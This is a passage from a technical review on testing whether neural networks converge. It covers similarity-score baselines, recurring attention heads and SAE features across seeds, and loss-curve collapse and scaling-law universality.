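The bottom row compares the early layers' score with the late layers' chance level. This comparison is still a valid test of whether the networks are unrelated, but 0.17 is a poor estimate of how similar the early layers are. If larger models have some layers with a high effective dimension, the procedure will subtract too much from their scores and can hide a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues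 could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they used a fixed middle or final layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

They also attribute at least part of the decline in Koepke and colleagues' experiment to the scale of the comparison, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection. This explains why the score falls, but the networks still lack the agreement on fine detail that full convergence would require. The best-supported part of the original claim is that networks share neighborhoods at a coarse scale.

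### Why untrained networks are needed

Shuffling tests whether two sets of activations are unrelated, but two networks that process the same inputs usually have related activations even if neither has learned anything. A transformer with random weights tends to produce similar activations for two questions that share most of their words, and so does another transformer with different random weights. The questions will therefore be neighbors in both networks. A score above the shuffled level can come entirely from the inputs and the architecture.

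The second baseline is therefore the same comparison between untrained networks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made it with 14 language models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. These are the averages over all 91 pairs of models:

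| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbor overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The CKA scores are hard to interpret. Models of this size usually have thousands of units per layer, and the formula gives a chance level of 0.72 for a width of 2,048 and 800 inputs. Training can also change the effective dimension, and with it the chance level, so part of the gap may not reflect shared structure. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of inputs to units, and say that centering the activations and checking neighbor overlap reduce the concern. Centering does not lower the chance level given here, because the formula already assumes centered activations.

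Neighbor overlap is better evidence. With five neighbors and 800 problems, its chance level is 0.006, so the untrained models agreed almost 100 times as often as expected by chance. Correcting for a shuffled baseline would have removed almost none of this agreement. A high score between trained models is therefore not enough to establish that they learned the same thing. On average, these models became less alike during training.

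Usama and Chang go further and describe the similarity that remains after training as a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics. The averages can't establish this, because the trained and untrained models may agree about different things. Untrained models might group problems by length or wording, while trained ones group them by subject. Both scores would be high, but little of the trained models' agreement would be left over from the start. The 162-model study found something like this in vision, where untrained networks resembled one another but not the trained ones. A researcher could test the claim by comparing each trained model with untrained ones, or by checking which neighbors the trained models share that the untrained ones do not.

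The result also depends on the layer. In the middle layers, the trained models had a CKA of 0.944, above the untrained average of 0.864, but in the layers after a model's answer had settled, the trained models' CKA was 0.274. Training may make some layers more alike across models and others less alike, so researchers should compare models layer by layer. The result does not directly contradict the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that more capable models will be more alike than less capable ones. Models could first diverge from their random starting points and then converge as they improve.

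### Are robust networks more alike?

When researchers claim that one group of networks is more alike than another, the second group is the natural baseline. In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022), Haydn Jones and colleagues found that adversarially robust image classifiers had much more similar representations than ordinary ones, whatever their architecture. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, chosen to make a network make a mistake. Engineers can make a network more robust by including such examples in its training.

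Their evidence relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet photographs. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim with four similarity measures and three datasets: ImageNet, a 100-category subset of it, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. They compared activations just before the output layer in networks at the same level of robustness, from ordinary training to training against the strongest adversarial changes.

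On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, so the original result did not depend on CKA. On the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbor measure correlated significantly with robustness. Although more robust networks had more similar representations on ImageNet, they chose the same category for fewer of its photographs. Robust training also lowers accuracy, which can reduce agreement, but the networks agreed far less often than their differences in accuracy allowed.

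To find where the disagreement arose, Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the representations differed on the photographs that the networks classified differently. The representations differed little, and on three of the four measures they were slightly more alike than those of the other photographs. The researchers then replaced the final layer of each of the most robust networks with a new one trained on the same activations. The new classifiers were less accurate than the original ones, but they agreed with each other more often than the original ones or ordinary networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

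The representations therefore shared enough information to support similar predictions, but the original final layers used it differently. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the final layers may not have had time to converge, because the representations they depend on become similar only late in training. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. So the original claim that "robust networks are more alike" holds for representations on ImageNet but fails for predictions on the same photographs.

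### Three references for a score

A similarity score for two trained networks with different architectures should be compared with three others: the score after shuffling, the score for the same architectures before training, and the score for two networks trained with the same recipe from different seeds. The following invented example uses mKNN with k = 10 and 2,500 inputs.

| Comparison | mKNN |
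|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | 0.004 |
| Two architectures, untrained | 0.15 |
| Two architectures, trained | 0.40 |
| One architecture, trained from two seeds | 0.50 |

The trained networks agree more than expected by chance and more than the untrained ones, so training increased their similarity. They agree less than two runs that differ only in seed, so changing the architecture made some difference. The last row shows that a new seed alone lowers the score from the maximum of 1 to 0.50. Without that row, a reader might compare 0.40 with 1 and conclude that the architectures have little in common. If the untrained networks had scored 0.45, the trained score of 0.40 would not have been evidence of convergence during training.

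The seed pairs should come from both architectures, since one may vary more across seeds than the other. Producing these pairs takes most of the compute in the comparison, because untrained networks require almost none. Koepke and colleagues used pairs of models of the same modality for a similar purpose. Such pairs are a reasonable substitute when no other seeds are available, but the models also differ in architecture, data or training recipe.

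All four comparisons need the same inputs, the same k and the same rule for choosing layers. To avoid the problem Shi and colleagues identified, a researcher can choose the layers in advance, or choose them using half the inputs and compute the scores on the other half. The shuffled score then comes from the same pair of layers as the observed score.

Similarity scores for different pairs of networks are not independent. Five seeds of one architecture give ten pairs, but each network appears in four of them, so a single unusual run affects 40% of the scores. A bootstrap for the average similarity should therefore resample the networks rather than the pairs, and leave out any pair that matches a network with itself.

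## Testing whether circuits and features recur

Similarity scores describe whole layers, so a high score does not show that two networks contain the same attention head or feature. One head may contribute so little to a layer's activations that replacing it would hardly change the score. To show that a component recurs, a researcher has to find it in each network.

### A search with a failure rate

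The search has five steps:

1. Define the component by what it does, without mentioning its layer or number.
2. Search every network with the same measure, inputs and threshold.
3. If the claim is about individual components, match them one to one between networks.
4. Remove or alter each candidate to check that it plays the role in the definition.
5. Report how many networks lack a confirmed component.

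Previous-token heads, the attention heads that attend to the preceding token, are a simple example. Trott scored each head on a text of n tokens by

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives token j when it processes token i. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones scores 0.32 on a text of 5 tokens and 0.14 on a text of 20. The threshold should therefore be well above these values, and every network should read the same texts.

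A threshold based on each network's own average and standard deviation can miss the component. Suppose a network has 24 heads, of which three attend only to the preceding token and 21 never do. The three heads score 2.6 standard deviations above the network's average, so none of them passes a cutoff of three standard deviations. In another 24-head network with only two such heads, both score 3.3 standard deviations above average and pass. All five heads pass a fixed threshold such as R = 0.5.

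Matching also needs a rule for whether two heads can share the same match. Suppose heads a and b in one network have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to head c in another, and b has a similarity of 0.3 to the second network's other head, d. Matching each head to its most similar counterpart pairs both a and b with c, for an average similarity of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs a with c and b with d, which lowers the average to 0.60. Allowing shared matches hides that the second network has only one head of this kind.

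The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or its average value. If the definition is right, ablating the component should worsen the predictions that depend on it more than ablating other components in the same layer does. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because transformers can contain backup components that take over when the main one is ablated. Ablating all the candidates together reduces this problem.

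| Result of the search | Further test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a head | Ablation harms the expected predictions | The component is present |
| Finds a head | Ablation has no effect | The head attends as defined, but its role is unconfirmed |
| Finds no head | The network still shows the behavior | Something else produces the behavior |
| Finds no head | The network does not show the behavior | The network did not learn the behavior |

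### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott applied this measure to ten English stories of about 1,000 words in the Pythia experiment described earlier, which had nine seeds at each of four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in their scores. The curve rose between training steps 512 and 2,000, consistent with the onset near step 1,000 at every size.

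The spacing between checkpoints limits the precision of this timing. Trott used 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps, and the last three were at steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Finer timing is possible. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used all 154 checkpoints of the nine smallest models in a related study of heads that may help a model interpret ambiguous words.

The curves also track the highest score of any head at each checkpoint, so they would look the same if a different head had the highest score later in training. Larger models have more heads, which could account for some of their higher peaks.

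The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent than the timing. In the smallest models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott instead divided a head's attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current one, the results on timing held, but those on layer position did not.

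As he acknowledges, attention patterns alone do not establish a head's function, so the evidence supports only a claim about when an attention pattern appears in this family of models. Even if all nine seeds at one model size had a head with this pattern, the method from the section on populations would give a 95% upper bound of 28% on the share of seeds without one.

### Which attention heads change with the seed

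In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues compared all the attention heads in a network instead of searching for one kind. They trained transformers in 26 configurations. Twenty-four covered every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLP layers (with or without) and optimizer (one of two). The other two were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, trained with each optimizer. They trained each smaller configuration with 50 seeds and each larger one with five.

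To measure a head's stability, they took these steps:

1. Record the table of attention between all pairs of tokens in a prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between this table and the table of each head in the same layer of another seed.
3. Average the similarities over the prompts and keep the best-matching head.
4. Repeat with the other seeds and average the results.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer gave slightly higher scores and the same general pattern.

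The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Consider a head that always attends to the preceding token and one that spreads its attention evenly. If the first token attends to itself in both, the cosine similarity of their tables is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.30 for one of 50. Two heads with different jobs can therefore get a score near 0.70 on a short prompt. Bali and colleagues also report that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself.

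Best-match scoring can also favor redundant heads, because a head with many near-copies is more likely to have a close match in another seed than a distinctive head is. The middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer, so redundancy may explain some of the stability of the early and late layers. One check is to compare each head's best-match score with its similarity to the other heads in its own network. If the two are equal, the match identifies only a common type of head.

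Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed the accuracy of those models. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, appeared more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with CKA, whose scores are not on the same scale as those for heads.

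In later layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more than ablating the stable ones, but the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern holds, researchers who study only the heads that recur will miss some of the important ones.

### Single neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives an early estimate of how many neurons recur across seeds. The study computed the correlation between every pair of neurons across five seeds, using 100 million tokens of text, and classed 1–5% of neurons as universal. Most of these had a clear interpretation. Some turned attention heads off, some changed how certain the model was of the next token, and others raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of tokens.

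*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which recur across models, through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the models use them. To show that two matched neurons have the same function, a researcher would also have to check that ablating each one changes the same predictions.

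Networks with a low share of universal neurons may still have learned the same features. If a feature is a direction that involves many neurons, two networks could share it even if no neuron in one resembles a neuron in the other.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually far more than the layer has units, and describes each activation vector x as a combination of only a few of them. In one common design, the SAE computes

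z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary direction for one feature, and the corresponding entry of z measures how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x.

An SAE has its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only this seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older design that penalizes activity instead of fixing k. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

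Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) repeated the test with dictionaries of three sizes in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained two SAEs at each size on embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns text into vectors of 3,072 numbers. They matched features one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions.

| Dictionary size | Active features per input (k) | Features matched | Share matched |
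|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that match falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, the unmatched features in a large dictionary are mostly rare ones that the SAE has not recovered reliably. The table is consistent with this theory but is not a clean test of dictionary size, because k also doubles in the last row and each size has only one pair of seeds.

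Counting every feature equally may also exaggerate the instability. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but they tended to lie in subspaces that recurred across seeds.

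Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

A close match in direction does not guarantee that two features have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether ablating matched features had similar effects on a vision model's output, using DINOv2 and SigLIP. Of 2,560 matched pairs in each setting, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Almost no control pairs passed, so matching is informative, but it can't replace ablating the features and comparing the effects.

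### Separating the tool from the network

The SAEs in these experiments describe the same trained network, so their disagreement comes from the tool. It gives a baseline for comparisons between networks. A researcher comparing networks A and B should train at least two SAEs on each and calculate three match rates: within A, within B, and between A and B. If two SAEs on the same network share 55% of their features and SAEs on different networks share 50%, the networks may hardly differ. If SAEs on different networks share only 15%, most of the gap between the two rates comes from the networks or from the method of matching them.

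All three rates need the same similarity measure. Cosine similarity between directions works within one network but not between two, because their units do not correspond and their widths may differ. Researchers can instead run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations of each pair of features, one from each network.

Peng and colleagues used correlations to compare features in Gemini Embedding 2 and an embedding model from Nvidia. In dictionaries of 131,072 features, about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. Their seed comparison stopped at 32,768 features and matched them by direction rather than correlation, so it does not provide a noise floor for these figures, and much of the mismatch could come from the sparse autoencoders.

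### Sameness up to a rotation

Features from different seeds may also match only after a rotation, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes. If matrices X and Y hold two seeds' residual-stream activations on the same inputs, with one row per input, a single rotation R should give YR ≈ X. A researcher can estimate R from one batch of inputs.

The proposal predicts that an SAE trained on one seed will fail on another seed's activations unless the researcher rotates them first. The paper tested this in a 104,448-weight transformer that tracks nested brackets, and in nine seeds of a Pythia model with about 70 million weights. It measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for worse than that. In the Pythia models, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

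This is strong evidence that a rotation aligns the activations as a whole, but weaker evidence that it aligns individual features. In the bracket model, the SAE also reconstructed random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations, explaining 0.94 to 0.98 of its variance, so good reconstruction requires little more than matching those two statistics.

Comparing individual features in the Pythia models gave a more mixed result. Rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. An intervention test in the bracket model was also mixed. After weight alignment, the effects of ablating ten components in one seed had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in other seeds.

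Another of the paper's results conflicts with its explanation. Matched dictionary directions from two Pythia seeds had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation. Yet the estimated rotations were indistinguishable from random ones, and after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,096 directions should have a similarity below 0.2. The SAEs for different seeds may have started from the same random weights, with many of their directions barely moving during training. Repeating the comparison with different SAE seeds would test this.

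The proposal also predicts that steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, will transfer between seeds after rotation. The Pythia experiments showed only that they transfer badly without rotation. No test covered a model larger than about 70 million weights, and the paper names models above 10 billion as the main open case. A pure rotation requires both networks to have the same width, so the proposal can't be applied unchanged to most pairs of architectures.

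### Models without attention heads

Some language models have no attention heads to match. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. In simplified form,

h(t) = A(t) h(t − 1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

where x(t) is the input at position t, h(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. Substituting the first equation into itself shows that an earlier input x(s) contributes

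C(t) A(t) A(t − 1) … A(s + 1) B(s) x(s)

to the output at t. The factor in front of x(s) plays a role similar to the attention that token t gives token s. However, these factors can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a threshold designed for attention does not carry over.

A definition based on interventions can be applied across architectures. To look for induction, a researcher can give each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and compare the loss on the two copies. If the loss is 9 on the first copy and 1 on the second, and ablating a component raises the second figure to 6, that component accounts for 5/8 of the benefit of repetition. The researcher can calculate this share for an attention head, a state-space layer or a group of channels. The size of the component still matters, since ablating a whole layer will usually do more damage than ablating one head.

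In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the features and circuits of transformers and Mamba. They found that most SAE features were similar in the two models and that Mamba's induction circuits were analogous in structure to those of transformers. The one consistent difference, which they call the "Off-by-One motif", was that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position. A researcher who blocked the state update only at the token's own position could therefore miss the circuit.

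The circuits therefore match in function and in the relations between their parts, but they store information at different positions. Comparing the features also requires the SAE noise floor described above, and several seeds of each architecture to show that the differences come from the architecture.

Newer work has begun to provide several seeds per architecture. Bali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen that followed six seeds in each of three families: Pythia-based transformers and two kinds of recurrent model, Mamba and RWKV. It found consistent phases of behavior during training across architectures. Matching behavior makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but confirming one would still require searching these models for the circuits and ablating them.

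## Testing whether curves collapse onto one

Every network has a loss curve, so researchers can compare how networks train without matching heads or features. Raw curves differ with network size, but in a data collapse they coincide after researchers rescale their axes by a stated rule. A collapse is evidence of shared behavior only if the curves could have failed to coincide under the same rule.

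### Finite-size scaling in physics

Physicists use data collapse to study systems too small to have a sharp transition. In a small magnet, magnetization fades over a range of temperatures, and the range narrows as the magnet grows. The finite-size scaling hypothesis is that a measured quantity m depends on the size L and on another variable t, such as the distance from the critical temperature, in the form

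m(t, L) = L^d f(t/L^c)

where the exponents c and d and the function f are the same for every size. If this is right, plotting m/L^d against t/L^c puts the data from all sizes on the curve f.

Bhattacharjee and Seno (2001), in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, proposed a way to find the exponents without judging the match by eye:

1. Choose trial values of c and d and rescale all the data.
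2. Take the points for one size and interpolate between them to get a curve.
3. Measure the vertical distance from this curve to the points for every other size, using only the range where they overlap.
4. Repeat with each size as the reference and average the distances. Call the result P_b.
5. Search for the values of c and d that make P_b smallest.

A perfect collapse gives P_b = 0. The width of the minimum gives error bars on the exponents. If P_b hardly rises when an exponent changes, the data do not determine that exponent well.

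They tested the method on two models from physics whose exponents are known exactly, using systems of size 10 to 90. They obtained d = 0.997 ± 0.04 for the first model, where the true value is 1, and c = −0.945 ± 0.02 for the second, where the true value is −1. The second estimate is almost three error bars from the true value. Finite-size scaling is only approximate in small systems, and the error bars do not fully account for that.

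A failed collapse may mean that the researcher used the wrong form of rescaling. For the specific heat of a two-dimensional magnet, logarithms gave a good collapse but power laws did not. Also, because P_b is an absolute distance, a very large d shrinks it toward zero along with every rescaled value, whether or not the curves match. Dividing the spread by the average height of the curves avoids this problem.

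### From raw loss to a normalized curve

Qiu and colleagues applied the idea to training in the experiments with chess games and generated images described in the first section. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Build a scaling ladder, a series of networks of growing size whose training settings follow one rule. The transformers' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048, which gave about 10 million to 80 million weights. The rule, called μP, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that training proceeds similarly at every width. For most weight matrices, the learning rate is inversely proportional to width.
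2. Find how long to train each size. The researchers trained every size at a constant learning rate and averaged the curves of five seeds. For each amount of computation, they found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law, t* ∝ p^γ, where t* is the best number of training tokens for a network with p weights. The power γ is called the data exponent.
3. Estimate the irreducible loss L₀, the part that no amount of computation would remove, by fitting L₀ + ac^(−b) to the final losses, where c is the computation used and a and b are constants.
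4. Normalize each curve. If x is the fraction of training completed, the normalized loss is

   ℓ(x) = (L(x t*) − L₀) / (L(t*) − L₀)

5. Measure the spread. The collapse deviation Δ(x) is the standard deviation of ℓ(x) over all sizes and seeds, divided by its mean. The noise floor σ(x) is the standard deviation of L − L₀ over the seeds of one size, divided by its mean.

With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of training. In every tested schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero, Δ fell below σ during the decay phase. Qiu and colleagues call this drop below σ supercollapse.

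It seems odd that networks of different sizes could vary less than repeated runs of one size. The reason is that step 4 divides each curve by that run's own final value. A run whose loss is 1% above average late in training is often still about 1% above average at the end, so the division cancels most of its bad luck. If the fluctuations at x and at the end both have standard deviation s, and their correlation is r, the normalized curve fluctuates by

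s √(2(1 − r))

This is less than s whenever r is above 0.5. Decaying the learning rate increases r, because smaller steps add less new noise before the end.

The noise floor σ does not benefit from this cancellation, so Δ < σ does not prove that sizes differ less than seeds. Suppose that σ is 1% and r is 0.9. The normalized curves of one size would then vary by 0.45%. If the sizes also differed systematically by 0.8%, Δ would be

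√(0.45² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.92%

This would count as supercollapse, even though three quarters of the variance came from size. A stricter test would average the normalized curves over the seeds of each size, then compare the differences between these averages with the spread among the normalized curves of individual seeds. Qiu and colleagues found that seeds caused most of the variation when the learning rate was constant, and they assume the same for decaying schedules. Their noise model supports this assumption, predicting that Δ is proportional to the square root of the current learning rate times the share of the run's total learning rate still to come. The image data fit this prediction well.

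### What broke the collapse

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether changes to their procedure would break the collapse. Without μP, the MLP curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were virtually identical. Raising the data exponent for the chess transformers from 1.02 to 1.2 shifted the curves of larger models downward, although it made the final losses only slightly worse. Subtracting a value far from L₀ also made the curves match poorly. Curves from a ladder that varied depth instead of width collapsed fairly well, but a small shift remained, and the researchers were unsure whether it would disappear in larger networks.

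Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested a wider range, from 111 million to 3.3 billion weights, which spans a factor of about 1,000 in computation. Because their optimizer, AdamW, keeps shrinking the weights, the effect of old updates fades. The fraction of training over which an update persists is roughly

batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

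with the batch size in tokens. They found that the curves collapsed if three things matched across sizes: this fraction, the number of training tokens per weight, and the shape of the learning-rate schedule. The published curves of Llama-2, a family of models for which the first two varied, did not collapse.

They then trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights, under matched conditions. The models' curves collapsed onto one, except for the run with 1.8 billion weights, which turned out to have a numerical fault. That run's curve visibly deviated from the others well before its raw loss began to rise. The collapse therefore holds for a specified set of training recipes, and a deviation from it can reveal that a run has departed from them.

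### Why power laws produce a collapse

Qiu and colleagues explain the collapse by assuming that the average loss at a constant learning rate has the form

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the number of training tokens, p is the number of weights, and the units absorb any constant factors. This formula is a neural scaling law, a power-law description of how loss falls as networks, data or computation grow. It fitted their measured curves well after the earliest part of training.

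Computation is proportional to tp. Minimizing the loss while keeping tp fixed gives the condition

μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν)

so the best training length t* is proportional to p^(ν/μ). Let r = ν/μ. At the end of training, the first power-law term equals r p^(−ν), and at fraction x it equals r x^(−μ) p^(−ν). The normalized loss is therefore

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (r p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

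The size p has canceled, so every network has the same normalized curve.

For example, let μ = ν = 0.5. Then r = 1 and t* = p, and a quarter of the way through training the normalized loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for every size. The table shows the results under other training rules.

| Training length and offset | ℓ(0.25) at p = 10⁷ | ℓ(0.25) at p = 8 × 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| t = p, correct L₀ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
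| t = 4p, correct L₀ | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| t = p^1.2, correct L₀ | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| t = p, L₀ too low by 0.0001 | 1.43 | 1.35 |

With t = 4p, every network trains four times longer than is optimal, yet the curves still collapse. A collapse can therefore confirm that training length grows with size at the right rate, but not that the length is optimal.

With a data exponent of 1.2, the values are much lower than 1.5 mainly because both networks train far longer. At p = 10⁷, the rule calls for 25 times as many tokens. Only the gap of about 2% between 1.17 and 1.14 is a failure to collapse, and a study with more noise than that would miss it. If the rule lengthened training only for the larger network, the values would be 1.50 and 1.45.

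The formula does not describe curves trained with a decaying learning rate. To explain these, Qiu and colleagues treat gradient noise as adding a loss that shrinks with the learning rate. They found that the ratio of this noise to the reducible loss L − L₀ depends on the fraction of training completed and barely on model size. A schedule therefore scales the curves of all sizes by about the same factor at each point in training, so they still collapse, but onto a curve with a different shape. This part of the explanation relies on measurements and approximations, not an exact derivation.

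### Checks on a collapse

Some of the agreement between curves is automatic. The definition of ℓ forces every curve to equal 1 at the end of training. Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the lowest achievable loss follows a power law in computation, all the curves have the same slope at that point, at least when the learning rate does not decay to zero. In the example with μ = ν = 0.5, the slope is −0.25. A straight line with that slope predicts 1.025 at 90% of training, and the true value is 1.027, so close agreement over the last tenth of training is weak evidence. A researcher should decide in advance to compare the curves at points earlier in training, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, and report the spread at each.

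Fitted parameters can also improve the match. Qiu and colleagues estimated L₀ from final losses, not from how well the curves aligned, but they refitted it for each ladder. Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves aligned best when they divided by the raw final loss without subtracting anything. This conflicts with the derivation, in which the curves align only if L₀ is subtracted.

Part of the improvement may be arithmetic. Suppose that L₀ is 1.8 and that two networks both finish at a loss of 2.4, after reaching 2.70 and 2.73 at a quarter of training. Without an offset, their normalized losses are 1.125 and 1.138, a difference of 1.1%. Subtracting L₀ before normalizing changes these to 1.50 and 1.55, a difference of 3.3%, so the same gap looks about a third as large without the offset. To compare rescalings fairly, a researcher should divide the spread between sizes by the spread between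 seeds under the same rescaling.

The best protection against flexible fitting is to hold out some network sizes. A researcher can estimate and record L₀, the data exponent and the normalized curve from the smaller networks, then predict a larger network's curve before training it. Bergsma and colleagues did something close to this when they fitted a formula for the normalized curve to small runs and used it to decide early which settings to abandon in large ones.

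Held-out sizes help most when they extend the range. The models in Qiu and colleagues' study span a factor of 8 in size. If a mismatch between the curves grew with model size p as p^0.1, it would increase by only 23% over that range, but it would double over a factor of 1,000. Logarithmic axes make small mismatches even harder to see. A 10% difference takes up just over 1% of the height of an axis that runs from 1 to 1,000, so a second plot should show the differences directly.

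In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, Seidler and Abel (2025) added noise to the images given to EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers. Accuracy dropped sharply around a critical noise level, and the drop was steeper for larger networks. The eight standard EfficientNets have 5.3 million to 66 million weights, which they considered too narrow a range to establish a power law. They therefore trained much smaller versions and found that the width of the drop shrank as a power of network size, with an exponent of about 0.27, over a thousandfold range of sizes. They take this as a sign of universal behavior within a class of models, but acknowledge that they cannot yet name the other members of the class, since the exponent has been measured only in EfficientNets.

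The same limit applies to collapsed loss curves. Qiu and colleagues saw a collapse in transformers and in MLPs, but they note that different architectures, datasets and training algorithms lead to different curves. This is because ℓ depends on μ and ν. A quarter of the way through training, an architecture with μ = ν = 0.5 has a normalized loss of 1.50, and one with μ = ν = 0.3 has 1.26. Each architecture's ladder would collapse perfectly, but onto its own curve. Testing whether two architectures share a curve therefore requires plotting both ladders on the same axes and comparing the gap between them with the noise.

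### Shared exponents and shared prefactors

Two architectures could also have the same normalized curve and perform very differently. Suppose that the scaling law includes prefactors, the constants that multiply each power:

L = L₀ + A t^(−μ) + B p^(−ν)

If both ladders train for their optimal lengths, A and B cancel from ℓ(x) just as p does. The normalized curve therefore depends on the exponents but not the prefactors. This resembles universality in physics, where materials in one class share critical exponents but not critical temperatures.

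Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current large language models form a universality class of this kind. They propose the law

L = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/w + c/h

where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, w is the network's width and h is its number of layers. They attribute the exponent of 1/3 to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The width term comes from interference among features, because a network stores more of them than it has dimensions. The depth term comes from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. The exponents are fixed, while a, b and c depend on the data and the details of the architecture.

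Under this law, the reducible loss is proportional to computation to the power −1/6 when width, depth and training length are chosen optimally. The prefactor therefore matters a great deal in practice. A new design that lowers it by 10% reaches the same loss with 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the computation.

For their main fits to Pythia and two other model families, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients and L₀. This kept them from tuning the exponents to the data, but a good fit does not rule out other exponents. When they let the time exponent vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, which is better evidence for a value near 1/3. The evidence on width and depth in Pythia is weaker, as they acknowledge, because they estimated three numbers from six models.

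These models are all transformers, so the fits do not test whether different architectures share exponents. Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification. They predict that some modified transformers, such as those that run the same layers repeatedly, will keep the exponents as long as the mechanisms stay the same.

### Exponents from the statistics of language

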